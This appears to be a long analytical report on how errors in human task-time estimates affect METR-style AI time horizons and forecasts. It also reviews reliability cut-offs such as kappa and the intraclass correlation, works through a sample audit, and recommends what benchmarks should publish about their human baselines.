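The figure is also out of date, since it describes models from early 2025. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of the original benchmark. People succeeded on about 72% of the original tasks. A conversion rate between software hours and computer-use hours would have needed constant revision.

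### Workers' ratings of everyday tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, found the flattest relationship between human time and AI success. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, into 12,078 concrete examples of about 150 words each. They then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 language models. For each example, a worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

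The same worker also estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ran from half an hour to 25 hours. Most workers gave this estimate after reading the AI answers, which could have influenced it, but the slope was almost the same in an analysis using times given beforehand.

The models succeeded 60% of the time overall. Mertens and colleagues calculate a slope of −0.27 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in human time, which would lower a 60% success rate to 53%. For METR's data they calculate −1.08, which would lower it to 34%. This comparison probably understates the difference, because the METR figure appears to pool weak and strong systems, which flattens the curve. METR's average slope for individual systems is about −2 in these units, whereas the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to individual models were mostly no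 steeper than their pooled one.

Time horizons are not useful when the slope is this flat. The pooled curve implies a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. METR advises reporting the percentage score in such cases.

A narrow range of task lengths can't explain the flat slope, since the reported times vary widely. Mertens and colleagues also removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, and the slope there barely changed, from −1.08 to −0.99.

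Noise in the time estimates is a more serious possibility. Mertens and colleagues dismiss it because, in their simulation, the typical error had to reach a factor of 5.5 before a true slope of −1.08 would look like −0.27. But the simulation added this error to the workers' reported times, which already contain any errors the workers made. If the spread in reported times includes the error, a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 would be enough, and errors of that size are common when people or language models estimate task times.

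For that to work, the true times would have to be much more alike than the reported ones, with about two-thirds within a factor of two of the median. That could be the case even though the work ranged from care notes to engineering reports, because the models always had the same sort of job, which was to write a short answer from a short brief that supplied all the information. A worker who reported 25 hours may have been thinking of the real task, including meetings and finding the data. The reported time would then be for a much bigger job than the one the model did.

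Grading errors would flatten the slope too. If the true success rate were 80% on one-hour tasks and 40% on ten-hour tasks, and raters misjudged 30% of the answers in each group, the measured rates would be 62% and 46%, and the gap would shrink from 40 points to 16. Each example had only one rater, so nobody can calculate how often raters would have agreed. The average score was 6.92, so a slightly stricter or more lenient rater could easily change whether an answer counted as a success. Raters may also miss more mistakes in answers to long, complicated tasks.

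Mertens and colleagues favour an explanation based on the kind of work, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and office tasks often don't. This may be part of the explanation, but the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only −0.29, almost the same as for the whole sample. The short written answers and the human ratings therefore seem at least as likely to be responsible as the change of field.

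Mixing different kinds of task can also hide the effect of task length on success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a curve of success against task length can't separate changes in the risk of failure during a task from differences between tasks. Suppose a model's chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of human time on one kind of task, and with every 100 hours on another. In an equal mix of the two, the model would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. Length would seem to matter little, even though it strongly affects success on the first kind. Testing the model on short and long versions of the same task would reveal that effect.

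The most useful follow-up would take a few hundred of the examples, time two or three workers writing answers under the same 700-word limit, and have three others grade the AI answers independently. If the slope became much steeper with measured times, the original time estimates were the problem. If it became steeper only on answers where all three graders agreed, the problem was probably the grading. If it stayed flat in both cases, that would be good evidence that human time predicts little about AI success on this kind of work.

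### Pay on SWE-Lancer

METR's July 2025 study reports that o1's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance jobs, was not significantly correlated with a job's price range. This result is harder to explain because the tasks are software. The roughly 1,400 jobs were worth $1 million in total, or about $700 each, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025).

If hours strongly predicted AI success, price would too, at least weakly, unless it were a very poor measure of hours. For example, if price correlated with hours at 0.5 and hours correlated with AI success at 0.4, we would expect a correlation of about 0.2 between price and success. With individual results for 1,400 jobs, we could detect a correlation as small as 0.06. Comparing success across a few broad price ranges is a weaker test and could miss a modest relationship.

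Timing people would be most informative on jobs whose price probably doesn't reflect the hours they take, such as low-paid jobs that look long and high-paid jobs that look quick. If AI systems mostly failed the long, low-paid jobs, the problem would be that price is a poor measure of time. If they failed both kinds equally often, something other than hours must make these jobs hard for AI. Until someone times people on such jobs, SWE-Lancer is mainly a reason not to use pay as a substitute for time.

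### Can one human unit measure general capability?

Critics of time horizons think we should expect these failures. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on METR's method, argues that tasks can be hard in many ways that have no common unit. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. The essay also argues that benchmarks favour problems with known, checkable solutions, which are the ones AI companies can most easily train their models on.

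Witkin adds that METR's results don't even describe software work in general. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin also checked 35 families of HCAST tasks and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. A model that has memorised a solution can complete the task no matter how long it takes a person, so human time would predict its success less well.

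Lewis's objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units would apply even if human time predicted success perfectly. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) was bigger than all previous progress combined when counted in hours, but a little over one doubling. We can't determine from the data which count is closer to the real improvement.

METR defends the time horizon as a description of performance on a particular set of tasks. It acknowledges in its January note that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude and that the measure doesn't suit every collection of tasks. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR still stands by the long-run growth rate on software and research tasks, which it considers more important than any single model's horizon. A commenter on *The “Length”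 of “Horizons”* compares the trend to scaling laws, which are also useful without a theory of why they hold.

This is a good answer to the Shannon and Amundsen example, since a trend on software tasks doesn't require every human achievement to fit on one scale. But accepting it means giving up the idea of a general measure. An "eight-hour horizon" means little unless we know which tasks it refers to, and the same note describes the range of tasks METR's suite is meant to represent as "not super well-defined". The defence would be stronger if METR defined that range more precisely.

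The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's work to tasks that depend on judgement and lack checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument probably takes a person much less time than many of the software tasks these models can complete, so a long time horizon on software tasks would have been a poor guide to their performance at scoring arguments.

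## How errors in task times change time horizons and forecasts

On software tasks, human time predicts AI success well enough for a time horizon to be meaningful, but errors in the task times carry over into the horizon and any forecast based on it. The pattern of the errors matters more than their size. Overestimating every task time by a factor of two doesn't change the measured growth rate, but making the same error on only the longest tasks can make the growth rate badly wrong.

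### The same error on every task

METR's formula depends only on the ratio of a system's horizon h to a task's time t. If every task's time is off by the same factor, every h is off by that factor too, and β does not change. All the points on METR's plot therefore move up or down together, and the doubling time stays the same.

The dates in a forecast do change. If horizons double every D months, the wait until a horizon of h reaches a target of H is:

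wait = D × log₂(H/h)

Halving the measured time horizon, h, adds exactly one doubling time to a forecast. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240). A tenfold error in every task time would move a forecast by only 3.3 doubling times, or a little under two years.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an essay that reanalyses METR's results with item response theory, gives an example of such a shift by defining the 80% horizon in two ways. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon is about 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks pull down the average success rate. Switching from the first definition to the second moves the essay's exponential forecast for a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029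 to October 2030, although its summary says the choice moves forecasts by no more than about a year. The 20-month difference matches the formula, since a 26-fold gap is 4.7 doublings and the essay's doubling time is 4.3 months.

The forecast date doesn't change if the target contains the same error as the task times. For example, a forecaster might ask when AI systems will complete jobs that METR's estimators would label as a month of work. If those estimators double the true length of every task, they double the length of the target jobs too.

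### Random errors

Random errors in recorded times make some hard tasks look short and some easy tasks look long. AI systems then fail some tasks recorded as short and complete some recorded as long, so their success rate falls more gradually as recorded time rises, and β in the formula gets smaller.

For a system in the middle of the range of task lengths, the 50% horizon, h, stays about the same because errors in opposite directions roughly cancel. The 80% horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β), falls. If β drops from 1 to 0.8, it goes from h/4 to about h/5.7. For a system with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 80% horizon would drop from 30 minutes to 21 without any change in the system's ability.

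If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale with standard deviation s, the measured slope is roughly β/√(1 + β²s²/2.9). For a true slope of 1, that gives:

| Standard deviation of the errors (natural log) | Example | Measured β | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect times | 1 | h/4 |
| 0.78 | One baseline per task | 0.91 | h/4.6 |
| 1.05 | METR's estimated times | 0.85 | h/5.1 |
| 1.28 | Typical errors of a factor of 3.6 | 0.80 | h/5.7 |

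The figure of 1.05 comes from METR's March note, which compared estimates with later baselines on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, while about 80% of single baselines were within a factor of three. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on the trajectories essay, recalls hearing that for some tasks only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. That is consistent with the 80% figure for estimates, because a time measured from one baseline is itself a noisy measure of the task's true length.

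For the strongest systems, random errors probably raise the 50% horizon as well. METR's January 2026 suite has few tasks close to 30 hours and none longer. A recorded time of 24 hours is therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a shorter task than an underestimate for a longer one. A system that completes the task is credited with 24 hours of difficulty, even though the task may take a human only eight hours.

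METR estimated the size of this effect with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The noise in the existing times can't be removed, so METR added more in varying amounts, made 200 noisy versions of the data for each amount, and measured how the horizon changed. It then extended this relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Three other success curves gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

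That agreement is a little reassuring, but the size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR doubled the noise, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0% and 150%, so the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% cut. METR also tried capping task times at eight hours, which cut recent horizons by 10% to 15%. The cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task estimated at six, so this result doesn't set an upper limit on the effect.

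A mislabelled short task can also raise a strong system's horizon. METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The fitting method penalises a failure ten times as heavily when the curve predicts 99.9% success as when it predicts 50%. A few failures on tasks with such high predicted success therefore flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task time. A difficult three-hour task with a recorded time of five minutes would produce such a failure.

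Correcting an 80% horizon requires deciding how much of the scatter comes from errors in the recorded times. These errors should not lower the horizon, but real differences in AI difficulty between tasks of the same length should, because they affect how often a system succeeds at that length.

The trajectories essay used one term for both estimated and measured times. It got an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for what a commenter took to be Claude Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 42 minutes. The statistician had built a similar model that treated estimated and measured times separately, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The two models differ in other ways too, but using one term for both kinds of times probably explains part of the gap between their results.

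### Errors that grow with task length

If estimators exaggerate long tasks more than short ones, the trend itself changes. With a calibration slope of 1.2, a task that takes ten times as long as another gets an estimate about 16 times as long. Each real doubling of the horizon then looks like 1.2 doublings, so:

measured doubling time = true doubling time / calibration slope

A true doubling time of 4.8 months would appear to be 4.0 months. With a calibration slope of 0.8, roughly what the software developers at SiP had, it would appear to be 6.0 months.

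METR argues in its January note that errors of this kind wouldn't affect its doubling time much, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. This is right for the long-run trend. Suppose estimators get the shortest tasks right and overestimate the longest by a factor of three. A 10,000-fold range is 13.3 doublings, and the error adds 1.6, which makes growth look 12% faster than it is.

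The same error matters much more over a short recent period. If horizons appear to have risen 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, but the error contributed 1.6 of those doublings, growth would look about 80% faster than it was. The note credits Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, with pointing out that consistent errors in the estimates for long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

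### What the sensitivity tests found

METR tested the effect of random errors by adding independent noise to the baselines, and reported in its January note that this had minimal impact on the results. The test supports the trend in the original paper, but independent errors largely cancel across many tasks, so it doesn't show how errors shared by many tasks would affect the results.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts, and the tasks that have only an estimated time, and carried the resulting uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times.

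| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% higher |
| Add a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times higher or lower |

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. For a doubling time of 4.3 months, that is less than two weeks, although it could add up to about four months over ten doublings.

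The changes in the horizons also affect forecasts less than their size suggests. If the doubling time stays the same, counting the failures would make a forecast about two months earlier, and a 2.3-fold error would shift it by about five months. The intervals widened by only 14% because they were already very wide. Most of their width comes from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty and which often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

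Changing the tasks has shifted the doubling time more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did. When METR switched to *Time Horizon 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A slight difference in difficulty between the old and new tasks may explain these changes. But the number of tasks of eight hours or more whose times were only estimated also rose from 8 to 26, so errors in those estimates could account for part of the faster growth.

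ErnestScribbler notes that if stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks, and METR is underestimating growth in time horizons. The reanalysis could not test for this bias.

Suppose the people who completed ten-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who completed ten-minute tasks. The ten-minute group would then have needed 20 hours for the longer tasks, so for that group the two kinds of task are 6.9 doublings apart in length, not 5.9. Correcting for this would shorten a measured doubling time of 4.3 months to about 3.7 months.

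That difference is invented but doesn't seem extreme, and its effect is larger than any ErnestScribbler found in the variations that could be run. People who attempted both easy and hard tasks would provide the best test, because their results would show whether those who took the hard tasks were also faster on the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test for the bias.

### Why the longest tasks matter most

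Recent systems' horizons depend heavily on the tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of those tasks have measured times. That is too few to estimate precisely an error shared by all the long-task estimates. Suppose each of the five had one baseline and an estimate made beforehand, with errors of the usual size. Averaging the five errors would give the shared error only to within a factor of about three in either direction. Even if the five estimates were exactly right on average, an evaluator couldn't rule out that long-task estimates are generally double the true times.

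For example, METR gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of one hour and Opus 4.6, released about a year later, a horizon of 12 hours. The last column shows how long after Opus 4.6 the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, if growth continued at the same rate.

| Assumption about the task times | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Wait until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
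| All correct | 1 hour | 12 hours | 3.3 months | 13 months |
| All twice too long | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 3.3 months | 16 months |
| Calibration slope of 1.2, correct at one hour | 1 hour | 7.9 hours | 4.0 months | 18 months |
| Only long tasks twice too long | 1 hour | 6 hours | 4.6 months | 22 months |
| Only long tasks half as long as they should be | 1 hour | 24 hours | 2.6 months | 7 months |

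Doubling every task time delays the forecast by three months, but doubling only the long ones delays it by more than nine, because it changes both the starting point and the growth rate. The effects in the table are somewhat too large, because they include the whole error in Opus 4.6's horizon, while METR's fit also uses its results on shorter tasks. The table also uses a line through two systems, and a trend through many would change less. Still, a forecast based on the last year of progress is much closer to the table's calculation than to the six-year trend that METR's noise test supports.

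Even without errors in the human times, the strongest systems' horizons are hard to measure precisely. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within two months, METR had measured Opus 4.6's horizon, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that covered Cotra's entire 15-to-40-hour range. The measurement couldn't show whether AI progress had already passed Cotra's year-end forecast or was still well short of it.

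The November update by Kinniment and colleagues depends even more on estimates because its tasks are much longer. These tasks extend the scale beyond the point where the old suite stopped being useful, but any consistent error in their estimated times directly affects the new part of the trend. The update's appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining is therefore as important to forecasters as its results. With a calibration slope of 1.2, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true doubling time of 4.3 months, and with a slope of 0.8 it would mean 2.9. Over five doublings, the two cases differ by about seven months.

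### Rerunning a forecast with plausible errors

A forecaster with access to the task-level results can test all of this by changing the times and repeating the calculation:

1. **Set the random error for each task.** METR's figures are a reasonable start: a standard deviation of 0.78/√n on the natural log scale for a task with n successful baselines, and 1.05 for an estimated time. METR left the SWAA tasks unchanged, because it timed them differently and they hardly affect recent horizons.

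2. **Choose the shared errors.** These should include one factor for every task, another for all estimated times, and a third for all tasks over eight hours, as well as a range of calibration slopes. Tasks with both estimates and baselines show how large the error in estimated times might be. For long tasks, where that evidence is so thin, the forecaster should try at least a factor of two in each direction.

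3. **Change the times and refit every system.** All the systems must use the same altered times in each round. Giving each system its own random errors would make shared mistakes look independent, and they would mostly average out of the trend.

4. **Refit the trend and record the forecast date.** Repeating this a thousand times or so gives a range of dates. Each round should also draw a new random sample of task families, because the choice of tasks adds so much uncertainty.

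5. **Run each shared error on its own.** If halving the long-task times moves the date by a year and nothing else moves it by more than two months, the forecaster knows which tasks to time next.

The recorded times already contain noise, and multiplying them by random factors in step 1 adds more. The spread of the results shows how sensitive the forecast is, but their centre will be further off than the original estimate, in the same direction. SIMEX uses that shift to work backwards to a corrected value. The alternative is to estimate each task's true time within the model. The trajectories essay recommends this but could not do it properly because the author lacked the individual baseline times, and it warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result.

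A forecaster should also repeat the exercise with different shapes for the trend. The essay found that four shapes fit METR's data about equally well, and they lead to quite different average dates at 50% success:

| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (steady doubling) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

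The fourth shape levels off and almost never reaches either horizon. The choice among the other three shapes moves the date of reaching the one-month horizon by ten months, about as much as a twofold error in the long tasks did in the two-system example. For the 125-year horizon, that choice moves the date by two and a half years, and errors in the current horizon hardly matter by comparison. METR's January note gives a more extreme case, in which changing one parameter of the AI Futures timelines model can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That parameter controls how much growth accelerates.

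Errors in task times can also change which growth curve seems to fit best. If estimates replace baselines for tasks above eight hours and those estimates are too long, the trend will bend upward when systems reach that length, even if true growth is steady. Anyone who prefers an accelerating curve because of the latest results can test for this by halving the estimated long-task times, refitting the horizons, and checking whether the bend remains.

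## Choosing cut-offs and judging a set of estimates

No single score shows whether a set of time estimates is good enough, because an error that hardly affects a ranking can make a forecast badly wrong. Researchers still often judge their data against fixed cut-offs, such as 0.75 for an intraclass correlation. The usual cut-offs come from medicine, psychology, content analysis and software project management, and AI evaluators have not agreed on any for task times.

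### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch proposed the common labels for kappa in 1977, for an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions between the labels arbitrary. *Guidelines, Criteria, and Rules of Thumb* (Cicchetti, 1994) covers psychological tests of cognition, personality and everyday functioning. Koo and Li (2016) wrote *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* for clinical researchers and published it in a chiropractic journal. Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which people sort text or other media into categories.

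The software rule uses Pred(25), the share of estimates within 25% of the actual effort. *Toward an effort estimation model for software projects integrating risk* (2015) credits this statistic to Conte and colleagues, and *Investigating Effort Prediction of Software Projects on the ISBSG Dataset* (2012) gives 75% as the usual target.

| Statistic | Source | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Up to 0.20 slight, 0.40 fair, 0.60 moderate, 0.80 substantial, 1 almost perfect |
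| Intraclass correlation | Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, 0.75 or more excellent |
| Intraclass correlation | Koo and Li | Below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, above 0.9 excellent |
| Alpha | Krippendorff | 0.80 for firm conclusions, 0.667 for tentative ones |
| Pred(25) | Software estimation | At least 75% of estimates within 25% |

An intraclass correlation of 0.8 is "excellent" by one set of bands and "good" by the other. Koo and Li write that there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability". They recommend at least 30 varied cases and three raters, and they apply the label to the 95% confidence interval instead of the coefficient. In their example, a coefficient of 0.932 has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good" to "excellent". Even with these precautions, adding very short tasks raises the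 coefficient without improving anyone's estimates.

People still use the kappa labels mainly because they are familiar. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* used them to describe agreement about shoulder injuries, calling them arbitrary but well known in orthopaedics. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* advises against them because how much agreement is enough depends on the purpose, and because researchers apply the labels to statistics they weren't designed for and usually ignore sampling error when assigning them. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* accounted for sampling error with a method by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which chooses a label that the data support with 95% confidence.

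For alpha, having too few examples in a category can be a bigger obstacle than the cut-off. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, recommends enough data for at least five chance agreements in each category. In OpenAI's labels for SWE-bench, 24.5% of tasks were under 15 minutes and 2.8% were over four hours. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would need about 83 tasks to agree five times on the shortest category, but about 6,400 to agree five times on the longest, and OpenAI labelled 1,699. An overall alpha would therefore provide very little evidence about agreement on the long tasks, which depend most on estimates.

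The 25% rule is far too strict for times measured the way METR measures them. With one baseline per task, even a perfect estimator would come within 25% of the measured time on only about 26% of tasks, because people's times vary so much. With four baselines per task, the share would be 49%. Reaching 75% would take about 13 successful baselines for every task.

Published formulas for software projects sometimes meet the rule. *Predicting Software Effort from Use Case Points* (2020) reviewed methods that estimate effort from descriptions of how people will use the software, and found an average Pred(25) of 80.6%. But researchers can tune such formulas on finished projects, whereas someone estimating an AI task usually gets one attempt with no feedback.

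A companion rule caps the average percentage error at 25%. The studies in the same review averaged 31.5%, so the typical result met the first rule but not this one. The average percentage error is also a poor statistic for task times. *Dataset Quality Assessment* (2017) notes that a single bad estimate can distort it. It also counts overestimates more heavily than underestimates. An estimate of a quarter of the true time counts as a 75% error, while one of four times the true time counts as a 300% error. The log ratio gives both errors the same size.

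### Setting requirements by use

An evaluator can instead start from how much error the intended use can tolerate. The requirements below are judgements, but the calculations behind them show what it would take to meet them.

| Use | Deciding statistic | Suggested requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking tasks | Rank correlation, and the share of pairs in the right order | At least 90% of pairs whose times differ by a factor of four are in the right order |
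| Sorting tasks into time categories | Share in the right category, and weighted kappa | Clearly better than giving every task the most common label, with few errors of two categories or more |
| Stating one system's horizon | Average log ratio on tasks near that horizon | 95% interval within a factor of 1.5 either way |
| Forecasting a trend | Calibration slope, and average error on the longest tasks | 95% interval for the slope between 0.9 and 1.1 |

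**Ranking** tolerates the most error, since doubling every estimate leaves the order unchanged. Rank correlation measures whether the order is right overall, but its value depends on the range of task lengths, so the evaluator should also count how many pairs of tasks are in the wrong order. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, with independent errors whose standard deviation is ln 2 on the log scale. Two tasks whose true times differ by a factor of two will be in the wrong order 24% of the time, and two that differ by a factor of four, 8% of the time. With errors as large as those METR found in its own estimates, a standard deviation of 1.05, these figures rise to 32% and 17%. METR's estimates would therefore fail the suggested requirement for fourfold differences but pass it for tenfold differences, where 6% of pairs would be in the wrong order.

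Estimates sort tasks more accurately into wider categories. SWE-bench's middle bands each cover a fourfold range. If tasks are spread evenly on a log scale within a band, estimates with METR's level of error would put 46% of them in the right band, while errors of ln 2 would put 61% there. Widening the band to a tenfold range would raise the 46% to 64%. For many purposes, using fewer, wider categories makes more sense than improving the estimates.

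The evaluator should compare the share of tasks placed in the right category with the share that would be right if every task were given the most common label, because *BRIDGE* showed that a method can easily do worse than this baseline. Weighted kappa then shows whether the errors are mostly between neighbouring categories. The evaluator should calculate both measures against measured times.

A single horizon depends mainly on tasks near the length at which the system succeeds half the time, so the average error on those tasks matters more than the average across the suite. A cut-off of a factor of 1.5 is reasonable because horizons are also imprecise for other reasons. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR researcher who wrote the January note had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The larger suite narrowed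 the interval, but its upper end was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Much more accurate task times would do little to reduce this uncertainty.

Even the factor of 1.5 requires about 30 tasks near the horizon, assuming METR's level of error in the estimates and four successful baselines per task.

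Horizons at higher success rates have stricter requirements. For an 80% horizon, the spread of the errors in the estimates matters as well as their average. For a 99% horizon, METR thinks a benchmark would need about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. No current set of estimates comes close to meeting the requirements for a 99% horizon.

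A constant error in every estimate is acceptable for forecasting, but not one that changes with task length. A slope between 0.9 and 1.1 keeps the error in the doubling time to roughly 10%. The average error on the longest tasks needs a separate check, because the slope for the whole suite can fall within this range when only the estimates for tasks above eight hours are wrong.

### An audit of six tasks

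Suppose an evaluator has measured times for six tasks and wants to know whether the estimates are usable. The numbers here are invented.

| Measured (minutes) | Estimated (minutes) | Estimate divided by measured time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| 480 | 900 | 1.88 |

At first sight, the estimates look excellent. They put the tasks in the right order, and each is within a factor of two of the measured time. The average log ratio is −0.09, which means the estimates are about 9% too low on average. Treating the estimates and the measured times as two raters gives an intraclass correlation of 0.96 on the log scale, which is "excellent" by either set of bands.

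By the software rules, the same estimates fail. Only three of the six are within 25%, and the average percentage error is 37%.

Kappa depends on which band includes the cut-off itself, a detail few people would think to report. With SWE-bench's time bands, the task measured at exactly 240 minutes could go in either "1 to 4 hours" or "over 4 hours". If it goes in the higher band, and the 60-minute task goes in "1 to 4 hours", every estimate falls in the right band and kappa is 1. If both tasks go in the lower band instead, one of the six estimates is in the wrong band and kappa falls to 0.78.

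The main problem, which none of these scores shows, is that the estimates are too short for short tasks and too long for long ones, with a calibration slope of 1.31. If AI horizons doubled every 5.2 months, a horizon measured with these estimates would appear to double every 4.0 months. A forecast seven doublings ahead would be more than eight months too early.

The estimates therefore look suitable for ranking tasks and for assessing a system with a horizon of one to four hours, where the errors are modest. For a system with a horizon near eight hours, the only nearby task has an estimate almost twice its measured time. The estimates clearly fail the slope requirement for forecasting.

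Six tasks are too few to support any of these verdicts firmly, as the 95% intervals show:

| Statistic | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, as a share of measured time | 91% | 56% to 150% |
| Share within a factor of two | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.96 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Calibration slope | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.49 |
| Apparent doubling time, if the true one is 5.2 months | 4.0 months | 3.5 to 4.6 months |

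The slope seems to be the best-established result because its interval excludes 1, but real data would be much noisier and would widen that interval. The calculation takes the scatter from these six tasks, which happen to lie very close to a line, with typical deviations of a factor of only 1.2. In real data, ordinary differences between people would add deviations of a factor of about 1.5 even if each measured time came from four baselines, and any estimator error would add more.

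With METR's level of error in the estimates and four baselines per task, the interval around a slope of 1.31 would run from about 0.6 to 2.0. A true doubling time of 5.2 months could then appear as anything from under three months to over eight. An evaluator with six realistic tasks couldn't tell whether the estimators exaggerated or understated differences in task length.

Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 290 tasks with the same spread of lengths as these six. Spreading the tasks evenly from one minute to 30 hours on a log scale would reduce that to about 100, because a wider range makes a slope easier to measure. Nguyen and Fithian count only about 66 tasks with estimated times in METR's January suite, and most of the long ones have no measured time to compare with. For now, forecasters can't show that the estimates meet the slope requirement, so they can only publish their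 forecast dates for a range of plausible slopes.

### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can't apply any of these requirements if a benchmark gives only one number per task. Human baselines in general are poorly reported. Kang and colleagues found that more than half of the benchmark reports that gave a human score left out the number of participants. The published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark of fine visual detail, is almost 99%, but Kang and colleagues got no more than 61% under any of their conditions. They used a sample of the questions and only two answer options, and participants couldn't zoom in. They stress that the original studies may have been careful, but nobody can recover the conditions from the reports.

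*Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds that published concerns about AI evaluation are much more often about communication and reporting than about how evaluators run their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that developers without a human baseline should explain why they have none, describe how they obtained any expert judgements they used instead, and justify using those judgements as a reference point. The same rules would work well for estimated task times.

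A benchmark that uses human times should publish:

- Who made the estimates and who did the timed attempts, including their number, experience, recruitment and pay. It should also state whether they knew the codebase and whether the estimators had seen a solution.

- The exact instructions for both groups. If a language model made the predictions, the benchmark should name the model and publish the whole prompt.

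- Whether each task's time is measured, estimated or predicted. In its July 2025 comparison, METR used symbols to show whether people had attempted all of a benchmark's tasks, whether there were only approximate times or a sample, or whether there were no baselines at all. Marking every task in this way would be better still.

- Every timed attempt, with its length, whether it succeeded, and why the person stopped if it didn't. An anonymous code for each person would let readers check whether the fastest people took the hardest tasks, which is the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for in METR's data.

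- Every estimator's original answer, as well as the combined figure. Under the averaging method in *OSWORLD 2.0*, a task that one annotator put at 10 to 30 minutes and the other at 2 to 5 hours would be listed at 65 minutes, with no sign that they had disagreed by a factor of ten.

- Agreement between estimators, as a typical factor as well as a coefficient. Koo and Li also ask for the confidence interval, the software and the exact form of the intraclass correlation, since there are ten forms and they can give different results on the same data.

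- The average error and the spread of errors in each range of task lengths, with the number of tasks behind each figure and the number that produced no usable time.

- Any human times that the evaluator changed after seeing AI results, with the reason.

For a suite of METR's size, all of this would fit in two spreadsheets and a page of text. Publishing most of it would require no new data, because the evaluator must already have collected it to produce the times.

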